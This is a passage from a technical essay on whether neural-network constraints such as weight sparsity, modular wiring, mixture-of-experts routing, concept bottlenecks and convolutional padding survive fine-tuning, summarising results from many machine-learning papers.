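Summary quality fell much more, even though every weight was free to change during fine-tuning. Thangarasa and colleagues conclude that sparsity harms larger models less. They base this partly on perplexity, which rose at 75% sparsity by 2.75 in the large model and 3.76 in the small one. But the proportional rise was slightly greater in the large model, at 33% compared with 28%. The DART results support their conclusion better, since the large model lost 0.75 points and the small one lost 1.33.

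Fine-tuning may have been too short to make up for the sparse pre-training, since it took less than 1% of the total computation for the large model. *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (2026) used far more dense training. It pre-trained a model of about a billion parameters with sparse steps first and dense steps afterward. The model matched the dense baseline's average of 52.7% on six tests when the first half of its training, 30,000 steps, was sparse and the second half was dense. It averaged 51.8% with 40,000 sparse steps and 51.4% with 50,000.

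Sparse pre-training does not always reduce performance much, even with short fine-tuning. In *MediSwift*, Thangarasa, Salem and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to biomedical models and added trainable prompts during fine-tuning. On questions about medical research, a 1.2-billion-parameter model scored 76.3% after pre-training with half of its weights, compared with 76.8% after dense pre-training.

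### How far did the released weights move?

Thangarasa, Gupta and colleagues also measured the cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle between the two) between each weight matrix before and after fine-tuning on DART. In the dense models, the distance was very small almost everywhere. In the models with 75% sparsity, it was larger for some matrices in every layer, mainly the output matrices of the attention and feed-forward blocks. The larger model's weights changed less than the smaller one's, with or without sparsity.

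Part of the difference between sparse and dense models may be geometric. Removing three quarters of a matrix's weights at random halves its norm if the remaining weights keep their values, so an update of the same size rotates the matrix by about twice the angle. But this effect would be the same for every matrix, so it can't explain why the output matrices moved most.

Thangarasa and colleagues do not report how large the revived weights became, but the cosine distance sets an upper limit, because revived weights start at zero and any growth in them turns the matrix away from its old direction. A distance of 0.01, for example, would mean the revived weights make up at most 14% of the matrix's norm. The paper plots the distances but does not list their values.

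The training settings would have let revived weights stay small or become as large as any others. Adam rarely moves a weight by much more than the learning rate in one step. Over five passes through WebNLG, the learning rates and batch sizes that Thangarasa and colleagues tried would limit a weight's total movement to between about 0.02 and 0.6. For comparison, GPT-2's weights typically have a size of about 0.02 before training.

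### Does the pattern of large weights survive?

After dense training, a network may have no exact zeros but still have the same few large weights as before. One can test this by training a sparse network densely, pruning the smallest weights again, and checking whether the new mask matches the old one. Peste, Iofinova and colleagues (2021) did this repeatedly in *AC/DC*, although their aim was to train accurate sparse networks with less computation.

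They trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on ImageNet for 100 epochs. After ten dense epochs, they kept only the largest weights in the whole network, trained those for five epochs, trained all the weights for another five, and repeated the cycle. The last dense phase lasted ten epochs and the last sparse phase fifteen.

Each new mask differed less from the one before, and the share of weights in each layer hardly changed. Peste and colleagues plot the size of the changes in their supplement but do not list the values. They consider some continued change in the masks essential because it lets the network correct bad pruning decisions. The learning rate also fell during training, so the later masks may have changed less simply because the weights were moving in smaller steps.

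Some weights stayed at exactly zero even in the dense phases. Peste and colleagues say this was probably because pruning had removed whole filters, which then received no gradient. Such dead neurons became common with heavy pruning.

| Weights pruned in sparse phases | Accuracy of the sparse network | Weights still zero after dense training | Pruned weights that never returned |
|---|---|---|---|
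| 80% | 76.3% | 3.2% | 4% |
| 90% | 75.0% | 10.5% | 12% |
| 95% | 73.1% | 22.0% | 23% |
| 98% | 68.4% | 49.8% | 51% |

At 98% sparsity, dense training left half of the network permanently inactive. A designer who wants zeros to survive unconstrained training should therefore remove whole filters instead of scattered connections. To recover full capacity, the designer should avoid heavy pruning or reset the dead filters.

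At moderate levels, removing the sparsity constraint recovered the lost accuracy. Peste and colleagues trained a network with phases of 80% sparsity but replaced the last fifteen sparse epochs with dense ones. It reached 76.83% accuracy, against 76.84% for a network that had always been dense. Its predictions were still somewhat similar to those of its sparse counterpart, with which it shared the first 85 epochs of training. The two gave the same answer on about 90% of test images, compared with 86% agreement between a dense network and a gradually pruned one.

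Sparsity also limited the memorisation of wrong labels, but this effect was less durable. In a smaller experiment, Peste and colleagues gave random labels to 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images. During sparse phases, the network tended to assign these images to their true classes. It increasingly learned the wrong labels during dense phases, especially late in training, when the learning rate was low. If a designer had chosen sparsity to stop a network from memorising errors, removing the constraint would have defeated that purpose.

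### Why released weights can displace the old ones

When the crosswise connections returned in the robot's layer, the same-side weights had already converged, so the remaining error produced a gradient only in the revived weights. Nittala, Gadhikar and colleagues (2026), in *AC/DC on a Budget*, found something similar in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 with 90% sparsity. By the end of a sparse phase, many of the active weights were small and had small gradients. When the dense phase began, many of the revived weights were close to zero but had large gradients, so they could outgrow the smallest active weights and replace them in the next mask.

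Nittala and colleagues also recorded when each weight in the final sparse network last changed sign. Most signs had settled by the end of the dense warm-up. Later changes occurred mainly in dense phases, partly because a masked weight can't change sign, but also because active weights rarely changed sign during sparse phases.

The value at which a pruned weight restarts affects both sign changes and accuracy. Nittala and colleagues describe standard AC/DC as restoring the weight's value from before pruning, whereas the 2021 pseudocode restarts it at zero. Restoring old values brings back part of the earlier dense network, so the next mask may resemble earlier ones for reasons unrelated to the training in between. With old values, most late sign changes happened in the early dense phases, while restarting at zero allowed them to continue. At 95% sparsity, restarting at zero also raised accuracy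 from 73.8% to 74.9%. At 90% sparsity, the gain was 0.4 points, within the uncertainty of three runs.

Much of the useful rewiring seems to happen quickly and to involve a minority of the weights. Shortening the dense phases from ten epochs to three had little effect on accuracy. Nittala and colleagues then replaced the dense phases with phases that trained only the active weights plus another 10% of all weights, chosen as the pruned weights with the largest gradients. At 90% sparsity, accuracy was 74.5%, against 74.7% with full dense phases. Choosing the extra weights at random gave worse results. In a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and 80% sparsity, a version of the method lowered perplexity from 23.0 to 21.3, though with only one training run per model.

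Unlike these dense phases, ordinary fine-tuning uses new data, which produce new errors, so both the surviving and the revived weights receive large gradients. The learning rate is also usually much lower, so the revived weights have less chance to grow as large as the surviving ones. Both differences should help the old pattern of large weights survive, but these experiments don't measure by how much.

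### Sparsity that makes a network easier to understand

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small, sparse transformers on Python code so that people could follow the models' computations. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The gradients and Adam's running averages still covered every weight, so a missing connection could return at any step if its update was large enough. Because the training procedure imposed the constraint, continuing to train without the zeroing step removes it.

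To measure how understandable the models were, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it, called a circuit, and counted its connections. Circuits in sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models with the same overall loss. The sparse circuit for closing strings had just nine. Another counted nested brackets by averaging a signal over all the preceding text, so they predicted, correctly, that the model would fail on very long lists.

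Apparently no one has published a test of whether these circuits survive fine-tuning with every weight free. The question matters in practice because developers would have good reason to switch to dense training partway through. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability.

We predict that Adam's first step would give almost every missing connection a weight about as large as the learning rate, except around dead neurons, which Gao and colleagues say are numerous. The new weights would be tiny, but there would be about 999 of them for every original one. If they grew to only 3% of the size of the original weights, their combined norm would roughly equal that of the originals.

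The circuits might still survive in a weaker sense. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested whether short descriptions of single weights held up on new text. The weights that mattered most to a sparse model's predictions were the easiest to describe, and about a quarter of their descriptions passed. If fine-tuning left those weights largely unchanged and the revived weights had little effect, a second pruning might recover much the same circuits. An experiment could test this by fine-tuning a sparse model freely, repeating the search for circuits, and comparing the number of connections and their roles before and after.

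Small circuits would not be enough on their own, because a pruned circuit may do a task differently from the full model. Jacob Drori's *Weight Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* replicates the main results and presents evidence that this happens even without fine-tuning.

### Few active neurons

A network with no zero weights can still leave most of its neurons inactive on any given input. *Long Exposure* (2025) traces this mainly to the exact zeros that ReLU produces, which let the program skip calculations. ReLU is part of the code, so fine-tuning can't remove the network's ability to produce exact zeros, but it can change how many the network produces by changing the weights.

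Ordinary training tends to increase the share of activations that are zero. *BitSparse* (2026) tracked a language model with 162 million parameters that used squared ReLU. At the start of training, about half of the activations were zero, as expected if random sums are equally likely to be positive or negative. The share rose quickly to 82% without a sparsity constraint. In a trained model with 8 billion parameters, 93% of the activations were zero, and the share was at least 91% in each of 256 batches.

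Both results describe pre-training. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) compared pre-trained Gemma 3 models with versions trained further to follow instructions. It measured how much activation sparsity each model could tolerate when activations were forced to zero. Among the larger models, the instruction-tuned versions tolerated more. A model trained for reasoning was also slightly more robust on a test of school mathematics. Further training therefore did not make these models more dependent on having many active neurons. However, a model could come to tolerate more forced zeros while producing fewer zeros naturally.

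### Merging a low-rank update into a pruned model

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune language models, freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it. After training, the user can merge all three into a single matrix, W + BA. According to *LoRS* (2025), merging can undo the sparsity of a pruned model.

For example, let W have rows (3, 0) and (0, 3), let B be the column (0.1, 0.2), and let A be the row (1, 1). The merged matrix W + BA has rows (3.1, 0.1) and (0.2, 3.2), so both zeros are gone. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-8 update has only 65,536 trainable numbers, but the product BA generally changes all 16.8 million entries. Restricting how many numbers can be trained therefore does not protect the zeros. The pattern of large weights may survive merging if the update is small, as it does in the example.

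Multiplying the low-rank update BA by the pruning mask before merging keeps the pruned weights at zero, but training should also use the masked update. Otherwise, the merged model will differ from the one that was trained. *LoRS* lists SPP and SQFT, both from 2024, among the methods that train small updates while preserving sparsity.

Another option is to keep the updates separate from the pruned matrix instead of merging them. *Sparsity-Aware Low-Rank Representation for Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) uses two low-rank updates, one for the new task and one that approximates the weights lost in pruning. The method saves time by stacking the updates' thin matrices and computing both updates together. The stored matrix keeps every zero, and the full model behaves more like the original dense model.

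## Can a constraint stay in force and stop serving its purpose?

Training cannot break a constraint written into the code, but it can make the constraint useless. The robot's symmetric layer stopped serving its purpose when a wheel wore down, but this can also happen without any change in the world. If a constraint blocks one route for some information and the loss rewards using that information, gradient descent tends to find any other route the code leaves open.

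### Separate wiring and separate functions

A designer may divide a network into modules, with many connections inside each one and few between them, hoping that each module will do a different job. The code can guarantee this wiring, but it can't guarantee that the modules will do different jobs. Someone who wants to isolate a dangerous capability in its own module, for example, needs the functions to be separate as well as the wiring.

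A common measure of separate wiring is Q, the share of connections that lie inside modules minus the share that random wiring would put there. Take two modules of equal size that are fully connected inside and have a fraction p of all possible connections between them. The share inside is 1/(1 + p), and random wiring would put half the connections inside, so

Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2,

which runs from 0 for a network without divisions to 0.5 for two unconnected modules.

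Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tested whether dividing a network's wiring into modules also divides its functions, using a task designed for two modules. Each module had 100 neurons and received an image of one handwritten digit. The network had to output the first digit if both were odd or both were even, and the second digit otherwise. Each module could therefore recognise its own digit and send the other a single bit indicating whether that digit was odd or even. The code fixed the number of connections between the modules, but training could change their strengths and positions.

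After training, they measured specialisation in three ways. They trained a new readout to recognise each digit from a narrow layer attached to one module, located the weights that mattered most for each digit, and checked how similar a module's activity stayed when only one of the digits changed. The readout and activity measures began to rise only above a Q of 0.49, where each direction has fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible connections. The weight measure rose earlier, but only slightly until Q reached about 0.4. At a Q of 0.35, with about 18% of the possible connections in place, the modules had hardly specialised.

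In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) looked for the conditions that make modules specialise. With 25 neurons per module, specialisation was still weak at Q values above 0.4. Test accuracy rose with the number of connections, so the loss favoured more communication than the one necessary bit. Specialisation was lower when the two digits were often the same, since knowing one then helped predict the other. When both modules saw both digits, they specialised mainly if they were too small to recognise both. When each module had its own output, one module often made all the decisions and so needed to know both digits. A shared output increased specialisation.

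The measurements also depended on when they were taken. In densely connected networks, specialisation collapsed as soon as the modules started to exchange signals, and it kept falling afterwards when the pictures were noisy. A module can therefore look specialised at one moment and not at the next, even though its input and weights haven't changed.

Letting the network choose between modules does not solve the problem either. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, trained about 20,000 networks on artificial tasks with 2 to 32 rules. In the simplest tasks, each rule set the weights for a sum of two numbers. Each modular network had as many modules as rules and learned how much each module should contribute, so it could have given every rule its own module.

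Training on the loss alone did not make each module specialise in one rule. Some modules were barely active while others handled several rules, and the problem grew with the number of rules. Making the choice of module depend only on the rule helped a little. Networks in which Mittal and colleagues assigned one module to each rule by hand learned faster and usually performed best, especially with many rules. Ordinary modular networks beat undivided ones by only a small margin.

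Functions can also separate in a network without modules. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, trained ordinary networks to add two pairs of numbers, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. They then froze the weights and searched for a mask that kept only those needed for the first pair. They found that a feedforward network had learned addition twice, in largely separate sets of weights. Keeping only the weights for the first pair gave 100% accuracy on that pair and 1% on the second, while removing them from the full network gave 20% on the first and 94% on the second.

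When the same kind of network used shared inputs and outputs to add or multiply numbers, the two operations shared more weights near the inputs and outputs than in the middle. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where information enters and leaves than on how similar the operations are. Béna and Goodman similarly found that modules specialise more when each has its own input. Separating the inputs may therefore do more to separate functions than removing a moderate number of connections.

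### Do experts keep their specialities after fine-tuning?

The small networks above learned their functions from scratch. Mixture-of-experts language models show what happens to existing specialities when training continues. Many of their layers contain dozens of subnetworks called experts, and a router sends each token (a piece of text) to a few of them. The code fixes how many experts there are and how many the router picks, but not what each expert does.

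Researchers disagree about how specialised the experts are to begin with. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes them as performing narrow operations, such as joining word fragments or enforcing formatting rules. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, argue that specialisation comes from the model's internal representations rather than the routing architecture. A router scores each expert with a weighted sum of the token's representation, so it sends tokens with similar representations to similar experts.

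If this is right, fine-tuning can change an expert's speciality without changing the expert or the router. Suppose a router scores one expert by the first number in a token's representation and another by the second, and picks the expert with the higher score. It sends a token represented as (0.6, 0.5) to the first expert. If fine-tuning an earlier layer changes the representation to (0.5, 0.6), the same router sends the token to the second expert. *Characterizing Recoverable Expert-Utilization Signatures in Fine-Tuned Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) found a matching pattern in two models. Updating only the attention layers changed expert use the most, and updating only the feed-forward layers, which contain the experts, changed it the least.

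Fine-tuning can greatly change which experts a model chooses. In *Router Prior Bias*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Moonlight-16B, which picks 6 of 64 experts per token in each layer, on 20,000 examples of mathematics or programming. On held-out text of the same kind, the fine-tuned model kept 47% of the base model's choices for mathematics and 48% for programming. Random choices would have matched about 9% of the time.

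Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs*, studied specialisation by language. They trained two models further on text that was about 60% Hebrew and 40% English, and gave each expert the score

(h − e)/(h + e),

where h and e are its average routing weights on Hebrew and English. An expert with weights of 0.012 and 0.009 scores 0.14, and they counted any score above 0.1 or below −0.1 as language-specific. The number of such experts fell from 72 to 41 out of 128 in Qwen3, and from 34 to 1 in Nemotron. A Nemotron model that they trained by supervised fine-tuning instead had 5.

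Bar Joseph and colleagues averaged these scores over all layers, but experts with the same number in different layers are separate networks, so opposite preferences can cancel out. They also added a small penalty for uneven use of experts. Without it, the routing stayed closer to the original. Results on language tests generally improved after continued pre-training, so the loss of specialisation was not a failure here.

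Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, found more stability when they ranked individual neurons by their contribution on text from a given domain. Supervised fine-tuning changed the rankings more than any other stage after pre-training. The median correlation between the rankings before and after it was 0.97 in OLMoE and 0.85 in Instella (1 would mean an unchanged order). Later stages barely changed the rankings, with correlations above 0.99. In Instella, however, supervised fine-tuning changed the rankings more than either of the last two stages of pre-training.

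These results are compatible with those from Moonlight. Zhou and colleagues added up each neuron's contributions over many tokens, and the ranking of those totals can stay much the same even if many tokens go to different experts. Fine-tuning may therefore preserve which parts of a model matter for mathematics without preserving the path a particular equation takes through it. A safeguard that depends on particular paths would be less secure, and *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (2025) reports that routing on harmful requests drifts even when the fine-tuning data are harmless.

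Experts can change their functions even when the routing stays fixed. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) tested a fine-tuning method called ExpertCondenser, which hardly changed the routing but changed the experts' outputs more than ordinary fine-tuning did. It also kept more of the base model's mathematical ability after fine-tuning on general instructions, perhaps partly because it preserved the routing.

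Lee and colleagues found that strictly preserving a model's routing can defeat the purpose of preserving it. Their gentle method nudges the router towards the base model's routing during fine-tuning. On mathematics, it raised Moonlight's accuracy from 29.4% to 45.8%, although the share of preserved choices rose only from 47% to 48.5%. They also tried forcing each prompt and each answer through the experts that the base model had used most for it. This preserved the groups of experts that tend to work together slightly better than the gentle method did, but the average over nine tests fell from 28.4% to 24.1% after training on mathematics, and from 39.7% to 31.5% after training on programming. In Qwen3, the gentle method barely beat ordinary fine-tuning for mathematics and did worse than it for programming.

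### Concepts that carry more than their names

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of human-named concepts, then predicts the label from those concepts alone. People can read the concepts to understand a decision and correct any that are wrong. The code ensures that the label predictor receives only the concept values, but not that those values mean only what their names suggest. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses the term information leakage for cases where the values encode something outside the set of concepts.

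Suppose a model must tell sparrows, crows and ravens apart using one concept, whether the bird is black. If the concept is strictly yes or no, the model can't separate crows from ravens, so its best possible accuracy is 67% when all three birds are equally common. But the concept value is usually a number between 0 and 1, and training can give crows slightly lower values than ravens.

| Value of "black" | Sparrow | Crow | Raven | Best accuracy |
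|---|---|---|---|---|
| As named | 0 | 1 | 1 | 67% |
| With leakage | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 100% |

Joint training, which trains both parts of the model together, minimises

label loss + λ × concept loss,

where λ sets the importance of the concepts. With the usual logarithmic loss, guessing between crow and raven costs ln 2 = 0.69 for each black bird, or 0.46 averaged over all birds. Leakage can reduce this almost to zero. Giving crows a value of 0.9 raises the average concept loss by only 0.035, so the leak lowers the total loss unless λ is above about 13. Even then, training could give crows a value of 0.99 instead, which pays off for any λ up to about 138. The label predictor needs larger weights to detect the smaller gap, but a higher λ does not close it.

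Every concept value in the table is correct when rounded to the nearest whole number, so a test of concept accuracy would not detect the failure. But if a person confirms that a crow is black and sets the value for black to 1, the model changes its answer from crow to raven.

Joint training tends to give the best label accuracy, as *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) notes, but it lets the label predictor shape the concept values in ways that people cannot interpret. In larger models, this can also reduce concept accuracy.

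*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images. The shuffled labels contain no information about the pictures, so a model that relies only on named concepts should do no better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. Another test replaced the model's concept values with ones based on the true concept labels, which lowers accuracy if the model had been relying on anything else. LF-CBM, an existing design, leaked strongly because its label predictor predicted the class from continuous concept values. The paper's new model showed no sign of leakage, even though it represents dependencies between concepts, through which information could also have leaked.

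### Position from the edge of the picture

Weight sharing should make a convolution respond to an object the same way wherever the object appears. But at the edge of the image, part of the filter extends past the border. Most networks fill the missing positions with zeros (zero padding), which keeps the output the same size as the input.

A row of five identical pixels shows the effect when a filter adds each pixel to its two neighbours. Circular padding, shown for comparison, takes the missing values from the opposite end of the row.

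| | Zero padding | Circular padding | No padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| After one layer | 2, 3, 3, 3, 2 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3 |
| After two layers | 5, 8, 9, 8, 5 | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9 |

With zero padding, the first layer marks the two ends of the row. After the second layer, each value shows how far its position is from the nearest end, though the input contained no such information. The signal travels one position further inward with each layer. A filter that reads only a pixel and its left neighbour marks only the left end, so a network with several filters can also distinguish left from right.

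*How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020) used a small readout network to trace position information in VGG16. The readout network had no padding and could not extract noticeable position information by itself, but it could predict position from VGG16's features. Its predictions became much worse when VGG16 had no zero padding. Adding padding to the readout network allowed it to learn position directly, and a wider border of zeros made the effect stronger.

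In *Position, Padding and Predictions*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) compared several ways of treating the image border. They likewise found that zero padding leads networks to encode position, and that leaving out padding prevents this. Position information helped in some practical tasks and hurt in others. It can help with photographs because they match a convolution's symmetry only roughly. Whether the leak of position information defeats the constraint's purpose therefore depends on why the designer chose convolution. The leak does little harm if the aim was to reduce the number of weights, but it matters if the network must recognise objects in unfamiliar parts of the image.

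### Reducing the capacity or removing the reward

In all three kinds of network, the constraint leaves more capacity than its purpose requires. Béna and Goodman's modules needed to exchange one bit but often had hundreds of connections. A concept value can take many levels even when the concept it represents has only two, and a border of zeros provides information about position that the shared filter alone does not. Training uses this capacity when doing so lowers the loss. A designer can therefore try to reduce the capacity or change the training so that using it no longer lowers the loss.

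Hard concept bottlenecks reduce the capacity by rounding every concept value to 0 or 1 before passing it to the label predictor. A model with k concepts can then pass on at most k bits. In the bird example, rounding stops the leak completely and returns accuracy to 67%, unless the designer adds a concept that separates crows from ravens. Long lists of concepts still leave room for leakage, since 20 yes-or-no values can form more than a million patterns. Training could misuse a concept that matters little for the label, but each misuse would count as a full error in concept accuracy, making it easier to detect.

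Some designs instead let more information through the bottleneck. Concept embedding models represent each concept by a list of numbers to improve accuracy, but *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* notes that they tend to leak more. Hybrid models, which are among those compared in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), add unnamed values to the bottleneck. This at least gives the extra information its own visible place, though nothing forces it to stay there.

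Training the concept predictor and the label predictor separately is meant to remove the reward for leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes two versions. In sequential training, the concept predictor is trained first, and the label predictor then learns from its outputs. The label loss can no longer push the outputs for crows and ravens apart, but Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that leakage can still occur. If the concept predictor is less certain that crows are black than that ravens are, the label predictor can learn to use that difference to tell them apart. In independent training, the label predictor learns from the true yes-or-no concept labels, so it never learns to interpret the values in between.

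For convolutional networks, removing the padding is the most effective way to reduce the position signal, but it shrinks the picture. Each layer with a three-pixel-wide filter removes two pixels from the width, so ten such layers reduce a 32-pixel-wide picture to 12 pixels. Circular padding preserves the size and adds no position signal to a uniform picture. In a photograph, however, it places the sky next to the ground, and the network could learn to use that seam to infer position.

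These remedies differ in how well they withstand fine-tuning. Rounding and padding are part of the code, so they stay in place whatever data the network is fine-tuned on. Rounding also blocks the gradient, because a small change in a concept value usually leaves the rounded value unchanged. Fine-tuning on labels alone therefore cannot change the concept predictor unless the programmer substitutes an approximate gradient. Independent training offers no such protection. Later fine-tuning both parts together on labels alone effectively sets λ to zero, so the value called "black" can come to represent anything that helps tell the birds apart.

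## How far does fine-tuning move a network, and does a short move preserve its properties?

A property that exists only in the starting weights can survive fine-tuning because the weights hardly move. This may have happened in the convolutional networks that d'Ascoli and colleagues freed from their architectural constraints. Whether a property survives this way depends on how far fine-tuning moves the weights and how much a small move can change the property.

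### When the weights barely move

If a network's weights change very little, its outputs change almost in proportion. The network's linear approximation makes this proportion exact, using the gradients of the outputs at the starting weights. Every network stays close to its linear approximation for the first few steps of training. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call training lazy if the network is still close to that approximation when training stops.

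Suppose a model with one weight w outputs α(w² − 1), starts at w = 1, where the output is 0, and is trained toward a target of 1. With α = 1, the weight has to reach 1.41, which makes the output 41% more sensitive to w. With α = 100, the weight only has to reach 1.005 and the sensitivity rises by 0.5%, so a linear approximation around the starting weight is almost exact. Chizat and colleagues prove that, for smooth models whose output starts at zero, the distance the weights move shrinks in proportion to 1/α as the output scale α grows.

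Width can have the same effect. Suppose a network sums the outputs of n neurons and divides by √n, the standard scaling in this theory. If every neuron moves a distance δ in a helpful direction, the output changes by about n × δ/√n = √n δ, so changing the output by 1 takes a move of about 1/√n per neuron. If the network divides by n instead, as in the mean-field limit, the output changes by only about δ, so each neuron has to move a distance of about 1 however wide the network is. Theorists call this regime feature learning, because the neurons come to respond to different patterns in the input.

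Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, measured the lazy effect by training networks with three hidden layers on 128 handwritten digits for about 131,000 steps. Relative to their starting size, the weights in the first and last layers moved in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the width of the hidden layers, and the weights in the middle layers moved in proportion to 1/n.

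A very wide, lazy network therefore stays close to its constraint set even on asymmetric data, but its outputs still change as much as the data require. If we removed the constraint from a symmetric network of this kind and trained it on asymmetric targets, its outputs could become clearly asymmetric while the relative distance of its weights from the constraint set went to zero as width grew. In the mean-field limit, by contrast, the neurons can move far, and symmetry survives on symmetric data because the neurons never leave the symmetric set.

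Practical networks are not always lazy. The convolutional image classifiers that Chizat and colleagues tested became less accurate when forced into the lazy regime, so laziness probably does not explain their usual success. Fine-tuning starts from a network that already has useful features, which leaves less to learn. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) reports that, across 14 language tasks, fine-tuning was often lazy when the task was phrased as filling in a missing word. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) proves an upper bound on the distance between a fine-tuned model and its linear approximation, but notes that fine-tuning does not always follow the approximation.

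### How many weights does reinforcement learning change?

In supervised fine-tuning, a language model learns to reproduce given answers. In reinforcement learning, it usually writes its own answers, and training makes the ones that score well more likely. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after each kind of training. It counted some methods that learn from fixed answers as reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

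They counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by at most 0.00001. In two further experiments, they repeated the training but froze every weight that had not changed the first time. The resulting models were nearly the same as the fully trained ones, with 94% and 90.5% of their weights matching. They suggest that the updates are sparse mainly because the models learn from answers close to those they would already give.

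Later work traced much of this sparsity to rounding. Language models usually compute in bfloat16, a number format with about eight binary digits of precision. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) calculate in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that rounding hides any update smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. For a weight of 0.02, the threshold is about 0.00008. Adam typically moves a weight by about the learning rate per step, which was 0.000003 in their runs. Training programs usually keep a more precise copy of the weights in float32, where small updates add up, so the bfloat16 value of this weight would change after about 26 steps in the same direction. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) reports that without that copy, rounding can permanently erase most updates.

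*SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared number formats during reinforcement learning of a 30-billion-parameter model. The table gives the average share of weights that changed from one update to the next.

| Number format | Weights that changed |
|---|---|
| float32 | 99.5% |
| float16 | 2.4% |
| bfloat16 | 0.6% |
| FP8 | 0.07% |

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated their reinforcement learning entirely in float32. The models performed equally well, but their updates were no longer sparse.

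Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, argue that rounding is not the whole explanation. They recounted the unchanged weights using a tolerance proportional to each weight's size, and found that 36% to 92% were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 19% after supervised fine-tuning. They also compared five models that different groups had trained from the same starting model with different data and algorithms. The sets of changed weights overlapped more than chance would predict (0.58 compared with 0.43 for the query weights of one layer, where 1 means identical sets). They conclude that the starting model biases updates towards particular weights. But rounding may account for part of the overlap, because a smaller update is enough to change a small weight, and all five runs started with the same small weights.

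How far the weights move also depends on the learning rate. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, trained small models to imitate larger ones, using answers generated by either the small or the large model. At a learning rate of 0.00001, between 85% and 90% of the weights moved by less than a millionth. At five times that rate, only 52% to 60% did. Which model generated the answers made little difference. Piskorz and colleagues also looked up the learning rates used to train the models that Mukherjee and colleagues had compared. The median was ten times higher for supervised fine-tuning than for reinforcement learning.

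Still, the learning rate cannot explain the whole difference. One reinforcement learning model left 77% of its weights unchanged at a rate of 0.000008, while a supervised model trained at a quarter of that rate left at most 15% unchanged. The length of training probably contributed, since *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that reinforcement learning changes more and more weights as it continues.

None of this protects exact zeros. The threshold below which an update is rounded away is proportional to the size of the weight, so it is nearly zero for a zero weight, and bfloat16 can represent numbers far smaller than any ordinary update. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of the weights receive a nonzero gradient at each step. If someone removed a pruned model's mask and continued training with reinforcement learning, nearly all the zeros would probably become nonzero immediately, except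 around dead neurons. A count that ignores changes smaller than 0.00001 would not detect this at first.

### Low-rank updates and changes by depth

Training only a few parameters does not necessarily make an update less disruptive. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) split weight matrices into perpendicular directions ranked by strength. Full fine-tuning slightly adjusted the strongest existing directions. LoRA, the low-rank method from the discussion of pruned models, often added strong new directions unlike any of the existing ones. Weakening these new directions after training restored much of the model's lost ability to predict general text and barely reduced its performance on the new task. LoRA usually caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning, but with some settings it caused more.

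It is also unclear how many directions a full update uses. Mukherjee and colleagues report that the updates from reinforcement learning have more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. But almost any matrix with a little noise in it has nearly full rank, and the result depends on how weak a direction must be to be ignored. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) reports that in one small model, 95% of the directions in a supervised update were at least 1% as strong as the strongest. Only 46% were at least 10% as strong, compared with 96% for pure noise.

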